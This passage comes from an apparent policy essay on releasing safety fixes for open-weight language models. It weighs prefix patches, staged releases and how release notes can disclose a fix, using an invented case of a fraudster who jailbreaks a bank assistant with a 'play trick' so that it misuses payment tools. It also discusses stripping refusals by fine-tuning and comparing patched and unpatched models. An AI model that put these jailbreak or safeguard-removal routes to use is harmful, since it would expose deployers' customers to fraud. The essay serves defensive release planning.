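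In the invented case, withholding the base model would have made the fraudster's work slightly harder at first. It would not have helped the bank, because the play trick works on version 1 whether or not the base model is public.

Researchers lose a good deal when a developer doesn't publish the base model, because many studies of what safety training changes have compared a chat model with its base model. Companies that want to train an assistant in their own way also often start from a base model.

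### Shipping the fix as an add-on

The developer could publish a small file for deployers to load alongside version 1, instead of a whole new model. Arif and colleagues make the most detailed case for this. Their patch is a learned prefix, 50 tokens long, that goes before every input. It adds only 0.003% to the size of a Llama 2 model.

To make a patch, the vendor needs a safer model for the old one to imitate. Training changes only the prefix, not the old model's weights. First, the safer model answers a set of requests, and training adjusts the prefix until the old model gives similar answers. Training then takes a safe answer from the safer model and an unsafe answer from the old model to the same request, and adjusts the prefix to make the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one.

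Ideally, the patched model would give every possible next token the same probability as the safer model. Companies often don't reveal those probabilities, so the method uses only the text of the safer model's answers. The safer model can therefore be closed or from another family. A patch for Llama 2 worked better when it was trained to imitate a safer version of Aya 23, another developer's model, than when it was trained to imitate a safer Llama 2.

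Arif and colleagues had three kinds of customer in mind:

- companies that run many different models and want to patch all of them using one safer model
- customers who run models on phones or on their own premises, perhaps with slow connections
- customers of a vendor that can't or won't give out the safer model itself.

The file is 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the full model. Training it took about 1.7 hours of processor time, compared with roughly 96 for the safer Llama 2 model. An ordinary adapter reduced toxicity slightly more (73% against 69%), but it was about 200 times larger. It also added 24% to the work of producing an answer, while the prefix added 2.5%.

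The table gives the main results. The toxicity figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 answers was toxic. The refusal figure is the share of 320 harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

| Test | Model | Original | With patch | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Llama 2 | 99.2% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxicity | Llama 3 | 98.3% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxicity | Aya 23 | 96.7% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
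| Refusal | Gemma 2 | 68.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal | Mistral | 70.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal | Llama 3 | 68.0% | 0% | 0% |

A third kind of patch, against gender bias, cut the share of Llama 2's sentences that contained gendered words from 29% to 1%.

The perfect refusal results came from models that the researchers had first fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, which made them comply with harmful requests. The patch therefore restored refusals to models that had few, which is easier than fixing one weakness in a model that already refuses most harmful requests. Three kinds of jailbreak also went from working every time to never working, but all these tests used harmful requests, so they don't show whether the patched models refused harmless ones too. The patched models and the safer ones have identical fluency scores to four decimal places, probably because they were giving the same stock refusals.

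The toxicity results are less consistent than they appear in the table. Elsewhere, the paper gives the patched Llama 2 toxicity rates of 18.3% and 43%, though these and the figure in the table are all far below the original model's rate. The patches also had side effects. Aya 23's score on a general knowledge test fell from 49.4% to 44.0%, while the Llama models lost less than a point. A Vicuna model with the gender-bias patch wrote almost identical descriptions of a friend who likes grey and a friend who likes collecting.

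A developer that issued several patches would have a bigger problem, because later patches partly undid earlier ones. Llama 2's toxicity rate in these tests was 43% with only the toxicity patch. It rose to 58% after the best method of adding bias training, and to 85% or more after the researchers added refusals too. Averaging the separate patches into one was worse still, leaving the model about as toxic as it was without any patch.

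The bank might well prefer a prefix to version 2. It could try the prefix without replacing the model and remove it at once if something went wrong, so it might need two weeks of testing instead of eight. If it had fine-tuned its own variant, it would have to check that the developer's prefix still worked on that variant, or have a new one made.

A fraudster can avoid an external safeguard released as a file by not loading it. Casper and colleagues say anyone who has the model can trivially disable such safeguards. Concordia AI and Zhipu AI agree but still consider them worthwhile, because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give deployers something to build on.

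Arif and colleagues measured safety and fluency but not what the patch reveals, so we don't know what the thief could learn from a prefix. The thief could run version 1 with and without the prefix, and any difference in its answers would come from the fix alone. This comparison is cleaner than one between two full versions would normally be, but it shows the fix's effect only on requests the thief thinks to try.

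### Combining the fix with a more capable model

Deployers have more reason to install a safety update that also improves their product. A large update also hides the safety work among many other changes, so the thief would probably learn less from comparing the versions. But the bank couldn't install the fix without the other changes, so it would have more to test and might need five months instead of eight weeks.

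This is also the only option that gives the fraudster something much better than version 1. If version 2 writes more convincing emails, the fraudster will want it, and can probably strip its refusals or wait for someone else to do it. This is roughly what happened with GLM-5.3. Zhipu AI added safeguards against malicious requests, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It had also trained the model to find software flaws, and GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of that skill, ahead of Claude Fable 5 (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Versions with the safeguards stripped out were soon available online.

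Concordia AI and Zhipu AI want developers to attack their own models before release, by fine-tuning or otherwise altering the weights, to find out what a hostile user could get from them. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any important change to a model's training, design or tools. A safety fix that changed only refusals might need just a few new tests, but one that also made the model better at hacking would need a full set.

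Few developers have reported running tampering tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most downloaded open-weight language models from ten organisations, all released in 2025, and only OpenAI's, for gpt-oss, described such tests. Others may have run tests without reporting them. In OpenAI's tests, according to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on practical biology questions.

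Thinking Machines, an American AI company, later did something similar before releasing its Inkling models in 2026. It trained variants to comply with harmful requests and tested what they could do. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the variants were no more dangerous than open-weight models already available, so it went ahead with the release. This is a sensible way to judge one release, but the standard gets weaker as more models come out. If every developer compares its model with the most dangerous one available, each can add a little risk and still pass. Concordia AI and Zhipu AI warn about this kind of gradual build-up and want developers to review the total risk as well as each increase.

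### Giving deployers the fix first

If the bank received version 2 eight weeks before the public, it could finish testing before the thief could compare the two versions. This protects the bank better than any other option from what the fix reveals. But the thief could still find the play trick independently during those weeks, and deployers who weren't told about it would have no warning.

Thinking Machines recommends a similar head start for people who defend computer systems, and compares it to the private warning that software makers get before a flaw becomes public. A small group would first use the model on the company's servers, then the public would use it under monitoring, and finally the company would release the weights if the evidence supported it.

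An open-weight developer can delay a release in this way, as Zhipu AI did with GLM-5.3. The company announced the model in mid-August 2026, gave it first to selected security partners, and published the weights after about two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. On the day of the announcement, Zhipu AI also published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects.

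Those partners, though, were evaluating a new model, not replacing an old one in their products. Two weeks would also be too short for the bank. A longer head start would require more secrecy, and any deployer that received the weights could leak them. The developer could instead host version 2 for the bank on its own servers during the head start, but the bank would then have to send customers' messages to another company.

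Smaller deployers, such as the student with a homework app, would probably come last and start testing version 2 at the same time as any attacker. A head start arranged through large cloud companies would do little for organisations that run models on their own machines. Gomes notes that only 39 countries have public cloud data centres. Independent researchers would also have to wait, so mistakes in the fix might go unnoticed for longer. A head start would make no difference to the fraudster.

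### How much the release notes reveal

The notes could describe version 2 as a routine improvement, as Mozilla does with its security fixes. The thief would then have to find the play trick by comparing answers or guessing. But the bank might also think the update is routine and put it off until next year.

At the other extreme, the developer could publish the play scripts it used in training. The bank could test its assistant with them right away, and other developers could check their own models, but the thief could try them on the bank's assistant just as quickly. The GPT-4 agent succeeded when given short descriptions of software flaws, which suggests that even a few sentences of explanation could help the thief a lot.

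The notes for this fix should describe the consequences and leave out the method. They could warn that version 1 can be talked into misusing any tools it controls, and advise deployers to update promptly and require human approval for payments until they do. The bank could act on that the same day, and the thief would learn only that some weakness exists.

Casper and colleagues want developers to be open about their research, methods and evaluations as well as their weights, because outsiders can't otherwise tell which safeguards work. None of the ten language-model developers they surveyed mentioned staged release or training against tampering. Only six described choosing training data with safety in mind, some in a sentence or two. Casper and colleagues also object that some major developers use legal terms or technical obstacles to discourage good-faith testing of their safeguards.

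The developer could meet their demand and still hold back the scripts for a while. It could publish how it trained version 2, how often the play trick worked before and after, how many harmless requests the new version refuses, and how well the fix survives fine-tuning. Researchers could judge the fix from those results, and the developer could release the scripts once deployers have had time to update. If the tests showed that someone could strip the new refusals in minutes, the fraudster would learn nothing new from that result, and publishing it would keep the bank from relying on refusals alone to protect its customers' money.
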